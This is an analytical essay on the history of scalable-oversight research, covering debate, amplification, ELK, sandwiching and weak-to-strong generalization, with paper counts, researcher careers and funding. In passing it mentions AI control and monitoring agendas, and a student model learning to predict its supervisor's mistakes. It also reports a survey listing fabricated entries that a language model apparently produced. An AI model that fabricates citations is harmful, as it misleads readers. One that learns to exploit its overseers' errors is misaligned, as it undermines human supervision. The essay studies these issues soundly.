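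The gap between 164 and 657 also isn't a reliable measure of which topic researchers thought more important, because some topics lend themselves to more papers. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a 2026 database, describes language models as so complex that the number of interesting projects on them is "just absolutely enormous", a view its creator came to partly through learning interpretability. Testing whether debate helps people judge hard questions usually means recruiting judges or finding a convincing substitute for them, so each paper probably takes more effort.

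The counts also depend on how papers are categorized. Each safety paper gets only one topic, so work on AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems could be counted under oversight, alignment training or monitoring. A paper on probing a model for latent knowledge could be counted under interpretability, or be left out of the safety total because the classifier has a separate category for truthfulness, reliability and explainability. The team admits that the boundary between that category and safety is fuzzy.

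The study gives one reason to doubt that forums caused most of the recent growth. In 2019, the team could link five of the nine safety papers to a safety organisation or funder it was tracking. In 2026, it could do so for only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text it could retrieve. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of organisational affiliations, far too few to explain the difference. Most of the newer authors seem to work outside the organisations closest to the forums, though some may read the forums.

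### The shallow reviews

Shallow Review, an annual survey of technical safety research, counts posts as well as papers. According to its *Methodology*, the 2025 edition covers the year to 30 November 2025. The team collected every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong posts filed under AI, arXiv papers with phrases such as "AI safety" in the title or abstract, and all papers by about 120 safety researchers. It started with more than 3,000 links, kept about 800, and sorted them into research agendas.

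| Agenda | Outputs listed |
|---|---|
| Sparse coding (an interpretability method) | 44 |
| AI control (limiting the harm an untrusted model can do) | 22 |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | 17 |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 |
| Supervising AIs that improve other AIs | 8 |
| Debate | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 4 |

Amplification has no entry of its own among the active agendas. That fits with Christiano's move away from it, but people who split tasks among AI assistants may appear under other headings. The review labels its lists "some outputs", and its team warns that leaving out a paper or a researcher isn't strong evidence about their relevance, so we can't treat the six entries on debate as a complete list for that year.

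The review lists 22 outputs on AI control for a single year, while the conference study found nine control papers in eight years. Part of the gap may come from how DeepSeek assigned topics, since monitoring is a separate category with 53 papers. But someone who looked only at conferences could easily conclude that hardly anyone was working on control.

Comparing one year's shallow review with the next is also risky. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. The team explained the latest jump by saying "We looked harder and the field has grown." It estimated that the field grows around 20% a year, which would have taken 300 links to only 360, so most of the increase probably came from looking harder. Other counts grew much faster than 20% a year over roughly the same period. Safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and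 2025. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post based on an arXiv search for safety-related phrases, with each paper counted once, reported 2,191 papers in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025, an increase of 74%.

The 2025 review also contained some made-up entries. A commenter from AE Studio, whose work the review described, reported that it listed three of the company's outputs with correct links but titles that didn't belong to any real paper or post. The review also listed a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", which didn't seem to exist. Its web address contained "example-critique", which suggested that a language model had filled in a template.

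The team had used language models to extract details about each link and format the final version, and said it had watched the results closely. The count of three outputs may still have been right, since the links led to real work. But readers can't detect this kind of error from the total, and most agendas probably didn't have someone from the organisation concerned checking every title. It would be unwise to conclude much from the difference between, say, six outputs on debate and four on weak-to-strong generalization.

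### How posts drop out of the record

Reviews that start from academic databases usually leave out forum posts. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that mentioned AI together with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found more by following references from 11 influential papers. They kept 383 of the resulting 2,783 papers. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example systems that perform badly when their data contains mistakes.

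Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue from this that AI safety is a much broader subject than existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. They have good evidence that the peer-reviewed literature is broad, but their search was poorly suited to finding the early work on oversight. It could pick up the debate and amplification preprints only through the references, and it was very unlikely to pick up the posts on obfuscated arguments. They call LessWrong and the Alignment Forum "central platforms" for some communities and acknowledge that a comprehensive analysis would include them.

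How broadly a team defines safety can matter even more. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, estimates that researchers released about 45,000 safety-related articles between 2018 and 2023. It uses a deliberately very broad definition, and a trained model classified the articles. Under the narrower definition in the 2026 study, the three big conferences accepted 215 safety papers between 2019 and 2023. Oversight would be a small part of either total, but it could look negligible in the larger one and quite substantial in the smaller.

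Searching for particular phrases can also miss early work, because researchers often start before they agree on a name for it. *A genealogy of AI safety* found only 25 arXiv papers on RLHF and closely related methods in 2021, four years after an influential early paper on the technique, and 1,777 in 2025. Its searches found very little work before 2024 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, and the conference study found just 27 papers on it. Yet in the data from Kirchner and colleagues, the corresponding group, alignment foundations, is the largest of the five, and most of that work was on the Forum.

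Following citations also tends to miss posts. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, found around 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and kept about 3,000 that Claude confidently classified as safety research. It warns that blog posts and anything else without an arXiv record are under-represented. A paper that built entirely on forum posts would have been left out because it cited none of the starting papers.

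Counts can miss laboratories' own work in the same way. *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* relied on arXiv papers with certain words in their titles and on papers linked from the companies' websites. When a reader pointed out missing papers, the team replied that most had not turned up in either search. It decided not to add them, because correcting one set of omissions by hand would have been inconsistent with its method.

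Authors can turn a post into a paper, but this takes time and doesn't always work. In 2022 the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda submitted to arXiv a forum post about grokking, in which a neural network suddenly begins to generalise long after memorising its training examples. The moderators rejected a simple PDF of the post, then rejected a version typeset like an academic paper, without explaining why. David Manheim had more success with a post by Scott Garrabrant on Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim for it. They expanded it into an arXiv paper, which took them and their helpers about a hundred extra hours. By 2022, according to Manheim, other works had cited it more than 50 times. The paper also contained new material, so being on arXiv may not account for all of those citations.

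Posts that appear only on forums are awkward to cite. In early 2023 a LessWrong user proposed adding a tool to generate citations, after finding no easy way to cite a post in an academic paper. Even with such a tool, Google Scholar would have had to index the posts before it could count citations to them reliably. The writer Gwern Branwen got his personal website into Google Scholar by adding a few lines of hidden information to each page, but most bloggers don't do this.

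Citing posts by hand also leads to errors. The bibliography by Kirchner and colleagues dates the July 2018 announcement of the Forum's test version to 2022, probably because they used the year they viewed the page. The error does no harm in their paper, which gives the correct year in a note, but anyone collecting dates from bibliographies automatically would place the Forum's launch after the ELK contest.

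### Citations to the founding texts

A ranking of the main oversight proposals by citations would depend heavily on how each was published. The main paper on amplification, by Christiano and colleagues, and the main paper on debate, by Irving and colleagues, are both preprints from 2018. The ELK report is a Google document, although Christiano lists it among his publications alongside his conference papers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* appeared as a preprint in December 2023 and then in the proceedings of ICML 2024, so an index will split its citations between the two versions unless it merges the two records.

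People can also cite an idea without citing its best-known paper. Someone writing about amplification might refer to Christiano's original blog posts, to HCH or to the later collection on the Forum. Adding up the citations to all of these could count the same citing paper several times, while counting only citations to the preprint would miss some of the blog's influence.

Dividing each total by the age of the text would not make the comparison fairer, because the field has grown so quickly. According to the arXiv counts in *A genealogy of AI safety*, researchers posted 7,672 safety papers between 2021 and 2025, and 6,004 of them (78%) in 2024 and 2025. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* came out just before 2024. The debate preprint had more than five extra years to be cited, but relatively few safety papers appeared in that time.

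A researcher's totals can vary enormously depending on which citations are counted. Rankless' *Jan Leike*, a page based on the scholarly database OpenAlex, lists 70 papers and about 7,200 citations for Leike. It also lists 12 papers with 35 "indexed citations", which include only citations from papers that others have cited. The larger citation count is about 200 times the smaller one. Comparing two proposals' totals would be meaningless if they came from different categories.

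Academic indexes don't count links between forum posts. The LessWrong post that shared the debate preprint by Irving and colleagues lists later posts and comments that link to it. Two of the comments date from 10 May 2018, eight days after the preprint appeared and much sooner than any conference paper could have appeared. The later posts include *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, from December 2020, but also a 2023 post about running a workshop on hostile disagreements. A link may show that someone took up the proposal, or only that they found it a useful comparison.

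Formal citations are ambiguous in the same way. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* cites the original papers on debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling as work that faced the central problem but was "restricted to primarily theoretical frameworks and toy problems". It then proposes a different kind of experiment. Each of those papers would have gained the same citation if the OpenAI team had adopted its method. Leike co-wrote the recursive reward modelling paper and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, so at least one member of the team did not learn of that earlier work from a publication.

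None of these datasets measures how often papers on oversight cite forum posts. The team that classified the conference papers suggests citation networks and forum posts as subjects for future work, and the reference lists of the 164 oversight papers in its dataset would be a good place to start. They would show which posts later researchers acknowledged, but not why those researchers took up the subject. Irving, for instance, cites the Forum post about obfuscated arguments but already knew about the problem.

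## Who worked on what at the laboratories

Job histories can help explain why a laboratory took up an idea, which citations don't. If a research programme starts when the idea's author joins and stops when they leave, the laboratory probably got the idea by hiring them. If the programme starts without the author, the idea must have come some other way, such as through a forum post, a paper or a conversation.

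### Where the authors went

In 2016 Christiano was at Berkeley and Dario Amodei was at Google. By 2018 both were at OpenAI, where they co-wrote the preprints on debate and amplification. Each year below is one by which a paper or other public record shows the person at that employer, so some moves happened earlier.

| Person | Employers | Main work related to oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI (2018), Alignment Research Center (2021), US government (2024) | Amplification and debate, then ELK |
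| Geoffrey Irving | OpenAI (2018), Google DeepMind (2023), UK AI Security Institute (2025) | Debate at all three |
| Dario Amodei | Google (2016), OpenAI (2018), Anthropic (2022) | Debate and amplification, then one of many authors on sandwiching |
| Jan Leike | DeepMind (2018), OpenAI (2021), Anthropic (2024) | Recursive reward modelling, book summaries, AI critics, weak-to-strong generalization |
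| William Saunders | Ought (2020), OpenAI (2022) | Factored cognition, then AI critics |
| Collin Burns | Berkeley (2022), OpenAI (2023) | Probes for latent knowledge, then weak-to-strong generalization |
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI (2019), later METR | Debates between people, then tests of what AI systems can do |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI (2021), Anthropic (2025) | Market making, then stress-testing of alignment methods |

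Work on debate moved with Irving more closely than work on any other proposal moved with its author. But Google DeepMind continued the work after he left, as Jonah Brown-Cohen stayed there and co-wrote the 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate with Irving. Amplification depended more on Christiano than debate did on Irving, and it faded as a separate programme once Christiano turned to ELK. Leike worked on the same problem at three employers but changed his method.

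Barnes and Hubinger both moved to other work. Barnes founded METR, which began as a project of the Alignment Research Center and evaluates the abilities of advanced AI systems. Hubinger had proposed market making on the Alignment Forum in 2020. It is a variant of debate in which a single AI looks for the arguments that would most change a person's mind, until no further argument would. He now leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in alignment methods but doesn't test market making.

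### What three companies published

Delaney, Guest and Williams counted the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for *Mapping technical safety research at AI companies* (2024). They included papers from January 2022 to July 2024 that were on a company's website or whose first author worked at one of the companies. They read each title and abstract, assigned the paper to the one category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices.

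Of the 80 papers, 31 fell under "enhancing human feedback", 19 under mechanistic interpretability, ten under robustness and nine under safety evaluations. No other category had more than three. Besides oversight work, the largest category includes ordinary RLHF and methods in which one AI rates another, and there is no separate figure for debate or amplification. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer the methods closest to RLHF, because these make products more useful right away, and considered debate mostly not ready for use. If they were right, oversight in the stricter sense may account for only a small part of the 31.

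The count also excludes unpublished work and anything a company released in a form other than a paper, so it would understate the work of a laboratory that explained its oversight research in blog posts. The first version omitted relevant papers because of a coding error. The corrected version, from September 2024, still gives the number of interpretability papers as 17 in one place and 19 elsewhere.

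Delaney and colleagues, whose count of papers stops in mid-2024, found none on controlling untrusted AI systems. By the end of 2025, however, Anthropic had a control team and Google DeepMind had a "loss of control" team that included such work, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025).

The same survey lists an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind. The company uses the term for methods, including debate, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems. At Anthropic, Leike led the Scalable Alignment team and Sam Bowman led the Alignment Evals team. OpenAI had a Safety Oversight group but no public alignment agenda.

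None of the paper titles that Arb Research lists under these three companies mentions debate. The prover-estimator paper appears in another part of the survey, so this doesn't mean nobody at the companies worked on debate. But the titles more often concern monitoring, audits and the inner workings of models. A 2025 essay by Bowman on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has a similar emphasis. It recommends building many largely independent ways to notice that a model is misaligned and correct course, including interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. Bowman had led Anthropic's first major experiment on scalable oversight only three years earlier.

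Arb Research estimates that safety staff made up less than 5% of the workforce at each of the five companies it covers. It worked only from public information and spent about two hours on each entry, so its lists are better evidence that a team existed than of how much the team did.

### Sandwiching: from a forum post to Anthropic

Anthropic's experiment tested sandwiching, an idea that Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had proposed in March 2021 in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a post on the Alignment Forum. She suspected that GPT-3 had learned enough about illness to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit, but that by default it imitated them. She argued that getting such a model to give the best help it can to people who know less about the subject would be good practice for supervising much stronger systems.

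The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to make it perform a task reliably without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts only grade the final result. With medical advice, for example, people with no medical training would have to work out when to trust the model without asking a doctor or opening a textbook, and doctors would then check the advice. If a method kept passing such tests, people might have some reason to trust it on tasks where there are no experts.

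Forum readers liked the post but disagreed about how much it would achieve. One commenter estimated an 80% chance that solving the problem across different subjects would require a major conceptual advance. The commenter compared the problem to writing a contract. A business owner knows what the contract is for and a lawyer knows the law, but someone who is both usually writes a better contract than the two working together.

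Few people ran the experiment. About 20 months after Cotra's post, a reader reviewing it in the comments could name only one big follow-up, by Bowman's group. The reader added that plenty of people were using RLHF to make models behave in particular ways, but few wanted to handicap themselves to understand the problem better.

Bowman and colleagues published Anthropic's test in November 2022. They simplified the proposal in two ways: participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced experts. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on specialised subjects, and QuALITY, which tests comprehension of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per question, though reading a story normally takes 15 to 30 minutes.

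One question described a land deed that allowed only single-family homes on large plots, and asked for the legal name of this restriction. The participant asked the model to define each possible answer, cleared the conversation, and then asked the whole question. Clearing the conversation helped because the model tended to repeat its earlier mistakes. The participant correctly chose "negative covenant".

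| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Story questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone, even though the model was unreliable and participants simply conversed with it. But each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one from each group because that person already outperformed the model. Including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%. The exclusion made sense because sandwiching needs participants who know less than the model, but it also made it harder to find cases where the model was no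 help.

A more serious departure from Cotra's design was that participants saw the correct answer after each question. This let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked, whereas someone supervising a superhuman system would have no answer key. Participants were also overconfident. When the group's confidence was at the scale's maximum, which counted as 99%, it was right 81% of the time on exam questions and 88% on questions about stories. The experiment showed that researchers could study oversight with the models they had, but it did not show that conversation was a safe way to supervise stronger ones.

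Anthropic may have heard about sandwiching without the forum. Cotra thanked Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, for comments on a draft of the post, and Kaplan later helped oversee the experiment. Bowman and colleagues also thanked Cotra. In July 2022, Bowman developed the idea on the forum in a post about testing oversight methods with a weaker model in the role of the non-expert.

### Weak-to-strong generalization: from OpenAI to outsiders

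In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. That December the team published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which used a weak model in place of the human supervisor.

The experiment has three steps. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, then use it to label new examples, and it gets some of them wrong. They train a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could have done. The main measure is the performance gap recovered:

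$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

In a hypothetical case, a weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, a large student model trained on its labels 75%, and a copy of the same model trained on correct answers 90%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the copy, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that did no better than its supervisor would score 0.

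A student model can outperform its supervisor because it may already be able to do the task and need the labels only to identify which task people want. But it could also learn to predict the supervisor's mistakes. The OpenAI team linked this danger to the human simulator in the ELK report.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
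| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Training a series of gradually larger models |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the conversations without the ratings |

On the language questions, the confidence reward raised the typical performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the strongest student. The last row of the table matters more for oversight, because RLHF depends on the kind of predictions it covers. Extra training raised PGR in that row by only about 10 to 20 points. The team concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models, and that none of its own methods worked in every setting.

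The students learned some of their supervisors' errors, especially when the gap in ability was large. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points, but finding that moment required the correct answers. Other features of the experiment may have made the problem too easy. The large models had been trained on a lot of human writing, possibly including discussions of similar questions, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in any text. Future models will probably be very good at imitating human mistakes, while these students had no special training in imitating small models.

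Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company broke up the Superalignment team. Leike went to Anthropic. At the end of 2025, Arb Research found "no named successor to Superalignment" at OpenAI. But by then researchers elsewhere had taken up the experiment, since the team had published its method and released code.

Some of their results were discouraging. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) used OpenAI's image-recognition version of the test, with supervisors trained for different lengths of time. Students recovered a steadily smaller share of the gap as their supervisors got weaker. OpenAI had seen a similar pattern in chess, though on language questions larger students had recovered more. If the image and chess results are the better guide, the method works worst when the supervisor is much weaker than the student, which is when people would most need it.

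*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains part of this theoretically. The main limits are the weak supervisor's quality and the training objective, and a student trained for too long fits the supervisor's mistakes. So the human supervisor, or any substitute, still has to be fairly good and know when to be unsure.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still follows OpenAI's three steps and uses the same measure. Arb Research estimates that between two and 20 full-time researchers worked on weak-to-strong generalization in 2025. The four papers it lists share no authors with the original OpenAI paper. Work on the agenda therefore continued without the team that started it, though on a small scale.

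### What company review keeps from outsiders

Companies decide which of their employees' work becomes public. A former OpenAI employee described the review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers and blog posts for anything that might reflect badly on the company. Most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not whether the work was sound. The employee said this affected which projects people were willing to start, because nobody wants to spend months on a paper the company may never release.

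Any count of papers misses projects that nobody started, which don't leave even a draft as a rejected paper would. Outsiders may therefore mistake a topic that was awkward to publish for one that researchers found unpromising. According to a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Transformer, the bar for writing about AI's benefits was much lower than for writing about its dangers, so the gaps in the published record are probably not random.

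These are anonymous accounts of one company, and they don't mention oversight research in particular. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind restricted publication more tightly from around 2022. Yet OpenAI released *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* in late 2023 with a warning about the training method behind its main product, so review evidently didn't stop all unwelcome findings. Laboratories also have better reasons for secrecy. Delaney and colleagues point out that safety research can help competitors build more capable systems or help attackers get around safeguards.

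Even published work can be hard to check. The OpenAI team's results on chatbot preferences came from a private dataset used to train ChatGPT. Outsiders could repeat the experiment on images or public language questions, but not on the chatbot data, which had produced the most worrying result.

### Borrowed ideas or new employees

Hiring explains how most of these programmes began. Christiano was writing about amplification before OpenAI ran experiments on it. Burns worked on latent knowledge at Berkeley, then became first author of an OpenAI paper that presents its experiment as a general way to study problems like ELK. In the paper, he thanks Christiano for "many formative discussions". The paper also cites forum posts by Christiano, Cotra and Bowman, but a team that could talk to Christiano directly would have needed the posts less.

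Sandwiching is the best evidence that a laboratory borrowed an idea from a forum, because Anthropic tested it without employing Cotra. The evidence is weaker because Kaplan read the draft, and because someone at OpenAI commented under Cotra's post, agreeing with it but saying that OpenAI was already doing something similar, largely because of Christiano. The post may have given a clear name and a test design to an approach the laboratories already favoured.

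The two explanations also overlap if the forums helped laboratories find people to hire. Saunders won a share of Christiano's 2018 prize, then worked with Ought, and by 2022 was first author of an OpenAI paper on models that criticise their own answers. Jan Hendrik Kirchner led the 2022 count of alignment research on the Alignment Forum and arXiv, and a year later was a main author of *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. We don't know how either of them was hired. Both had done research that laboratories could judge directly, and they might have been hired even if no recruiter had read the forum.

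## Where the grants went

Foundations and governments, unlike companies, often have to explain in public why they fund a line of research. Their grant pages therefore show what they funded and when, and sometimes what persuaded them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has the longest such record for oversight research. The table lists some of its early grants alongside the evidence that existed at the time.

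| Date | Recipient | Sum | Evidence on the idea by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Ought | $525,000 | Blog posts on amplification and the first objections to it |
| November 2019 | Ought | $1,000,000 | Success on small puzzles, inconclusive trials with people |
| January 2020 | Ought | $1,593,333 | Much the same |
| March 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $265,000 | The ELK report and contest, but no solution |
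| June 2022 | Sam Bowman's project, New York University | $40,000 | Sandwiching proposed but barely tested |
| November 2022 | Alignment Research Center | $1,250,000 | Still no solution to ELK |

### A blog post and a trusted adviser

Open Philanthropy gave its fullest argument for the smallest of the three grants to Ought. In *Ought — General Support (2018)*, it said that it considered amplification important and neglected, that Christiano was excited by Ought's plan, and that "we trust his judgement". It also thought Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, would change course if the plan ran into trouble, and it saw minor signs that Ought was well run, such as a place in a start-up accelerator.

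Five months before the amplification preprint appeared, the foundation referred readers to one of Christiano's blog posts to explain amplification's relevance to AI alignment. It did not expect Ought to produce many academic papers and would treat any as "a bonus". It planned to look at online write-ups and code as well as any papers, and leaned strongly towards renewing the grant if the progress impressed its staff and technical advisers.

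This is unusually direct evidence of a funder relying on a blog. But Christiano was one of the foundation's technical advisers and was giving Ought a grant of his own. He could have explained amplification to the foundation in person, so the foundation may have cited the post only for convenience.

Few other people in 2018 knew amplification well enough to judge a plan for testing it, so it made sense to ask Christiano, though he also had more reason than anyone to like the plan. MIRI published Yudkowsky's critique in the same month, and the foundation didn't address it in its stated case for the grant. Even so, the grant looks reasonable given the evidence at the time, because Ought proposed to test the assumption that Yudkowsky doubted, and Yudkowsky himself wanted people to fund Christiano's work.

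The later grants are harder to assess. By the end of 2019, Ought's trials had given no clear answer, and Ought was ending them to build Elicit. Within about three months, Open Philanthropy gave it almost $2.6 million more. In *Ought — General Support (2020)*, the foundation still described Ought's work as research on factored cognition and said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

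Ought was free to spend this money on Elicit because all three grants were for general support. The foundation had counted Ought's flexibility as a strength from the start. The published reasons for the grants contain no sign that the experiments changed the foundation's confidence in the idea.

### Christiano's next organisation

Open Philanthropy said much less about the Alignment Research Center. It explained the first grant by saying that the Center develops alignment strategies that industry can adopt today and scale to future systems. Eight months later, it gave nearly the same reason for a two-year grant almost five times as large.

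These sentences describe the Center's aims, but they fit ELK poorly because ELK had no solution yet for industry to adopt. Some of the money may have been for other work, since the Center also housed the evaluation project that became METR. The first grant was slightly smaller than the total the Center awarded in ELK prizes.

Open Philanthropy had little need of the Google document to learn about ELK, because Ajeya Cotra, one of the document's three authors, worked there. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, sat on the Center's board during the contest. These ties make it impossible to tell how much the document itself contributed to the grants, though they don't show that the grants were undeserved.

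### Small university grants and open calls

The university grants closest to oversight were small. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Language Model Alignment Research* reproduces the foundation's description of Bowman's grant, which was to develop a dataset and methods for alignment research on language models. The grant was $40,000 over three years. The foundation changed the figure in April 2024, so it may originally have promised a different amount.

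Longterm Wiki also lists $153,820 for alignment research by Clark Barrett and Scott Viteri at Stanford, and $140,000 for Daniel Brown's work at the University of Utah on checking how far an AI system shares human values. Together the three grants come to about a ninth of what Ought received. Their short descriptions give the researcher and the subject but cite no paper or post.

A funder that issues a call for proposals names the problems before anyone applies. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for alignment projects on deep-learning systems listed better techniques for human feedback as one of four topics. Cotra's forum post on sandwiching had discussed a similar topic earlier that year. The foundation's 2025 call offered about $40 million across 21 research areas, so applicants had many more ways to qualify.

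OpenAI launched its $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, on the same day it released *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The company invited outsiders to work on problems including weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight and interpretability. The money may therefore have prompted some of the later work on weak-to-strong generalization as much as the preprint did.

### The Alignment Project

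The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, chose its grants more the way a conference chooses papers. It started in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and foundations, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. By February 2026 the total had passed £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of it. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can ensure very capable AI is safe, and that it wanted to support ideas people can pursue outside the leading laboratories.

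The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff scored them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. They then helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects received funding, about one in thirteen applications.

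According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the fund required projects to help either prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt or design systems that don't attempt them. Oversight could contribute to both, but the fund didn't single it out.

LawZero's Scientist AI is the closest to oversight of the three projects the Institute describes in its announcement. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language people can read. This has something in common with debate, although the description doesn't include a weaker judge who picks a winner. The other two projects deal with the economics of incentives and with making training more predictable. The Institute picked the three to show the fund's range, so we can't infer from them how many of the 60 projects concern oversight.

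LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, was on the project's advisory board when it launched. The Institute doesn't mention the board in its account of the selection, so he may not have been involved. But the field has so few senior people that personal ties evidently remain even in an open competition.

The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The Institute had expected to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

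### $160 million for Irving's team

In July 2026 a month-old non-profit called Resolution, led by Geoffrey Irving, announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the foundation's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

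Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) presents the grant to Resolution as an example of committing large sums from the start where the foundation has high conviction. It states the general policy as "when we believe in a team, we want to fund them generously". It describes Resolution's work only as "scaling rigorous alignment research".

Neither announcement mentions debate. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up alignment theory, run experiments in several areas and pass some of the money on to other groups. Counting the $160 million as debate funding would therefore be wrong, though Irving's long record on debate probably helped him win the money.

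The grant is about 300 times the size of Ought's first one, and the foundation had far more evidence to consider. By 2026 Irving had co-written two major theory papers on debate and a safety case sketch, and other researchers had tested debate on judges. The theory was still unsettled, however, and the correction to the prover-estimator theorem appeared in the same month as the announcement. Yet the foundation's published reason is again mostly confidence in people, and this time it doesn't cite a post or a paper.

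This is partly because the foundation has much more to spend. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Faster investigations probably favour people the investigators already know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for his own team, told Transformer that taking on someone familiar is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger.

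### What companies spend

For most of this period, grants were probably a small part of the money spent on oversight. In the 2023 shallow review, Gavin Leech of Arb Research wrote that the big laboratories "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight". The review estimated staff and resources for each research agenda, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* updated the figures.

| Agenda | Staff, 2023 | Money, 2023 | Staff, 2024 | Announced funding, 2023–24 |
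|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment | About 30 | About $100 million of computing | 10 to 50 | No figure |
| Google DeepMind's oversight work, including debate | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No figure |
| Bowman and Perez's oversight work, linked to Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No figure |
| Theory at the Alignment Research Center | Unknown | Unknown | 1 to 10 | $1.7 million |
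| AI control at Redwood Research | About 10 | $5.3 million (whole organisation) | 9 | $6.4 million |

Most of the gaps are in the company rows. A non-profit's funders usually announce their grants, but a company pays its researchers out of its general budget and needn't publish the amount. It may not have a clear figure, because the same engineers and computers can serve both safety research and products. For instance, improving the way people rate a chatbot's answers may make the chatbot both safer and easier to sell. The 2024 review lists Anthropic's announced funding as $4 billion, with "safety fraction unknown".

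The $100 million figure for Superalignment is also uncertain. It is an estimate of the value of the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised the team. A commenter under the 2024 review recalled that Leike had accused OpenAI of not keeping the promise. Even a third of that computing power would have been worth about ten times as much as all three grants to Ought combined.

The 2024 team spent only about an hour on each entry, so its estimates are good enough to distinguish a team of five from one of fifty, but not to rank agendas of similar size. Arb Research disclosed that Open Philanthropy gave some money to the 2024 edition and that Coefficient Giving funded the 2025 edition, so the figures on who funds whom come partly from people the largest funder was paying.

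Outsiders can't fully reconstruct the foundation's spending either. In late 2025 Transformer put the foundation's grants for "navigating transformative AI" at more than $205 million since January 2024. The foundation's later figures for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million. The two totals may cover different categories, and the foundation may list grants some time after committing the money.

### Few funders and close ties

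Open Philanthropy was also the philanthropic funder credited most often in the safety papers that the three big machine-learning conferences accepted between 2019 and 2026. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with ten for the Long-Term Future Fund and eight for the Future of Life Institute, two smaller funders concerned with catastrophic risks. Those 120 are only about 5% of all the safety papers, but a fifth of the roughly 600 with a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder. The counts don't show how many of the papers were about oversight, or whether a credited funder had any say in a paper's topic.

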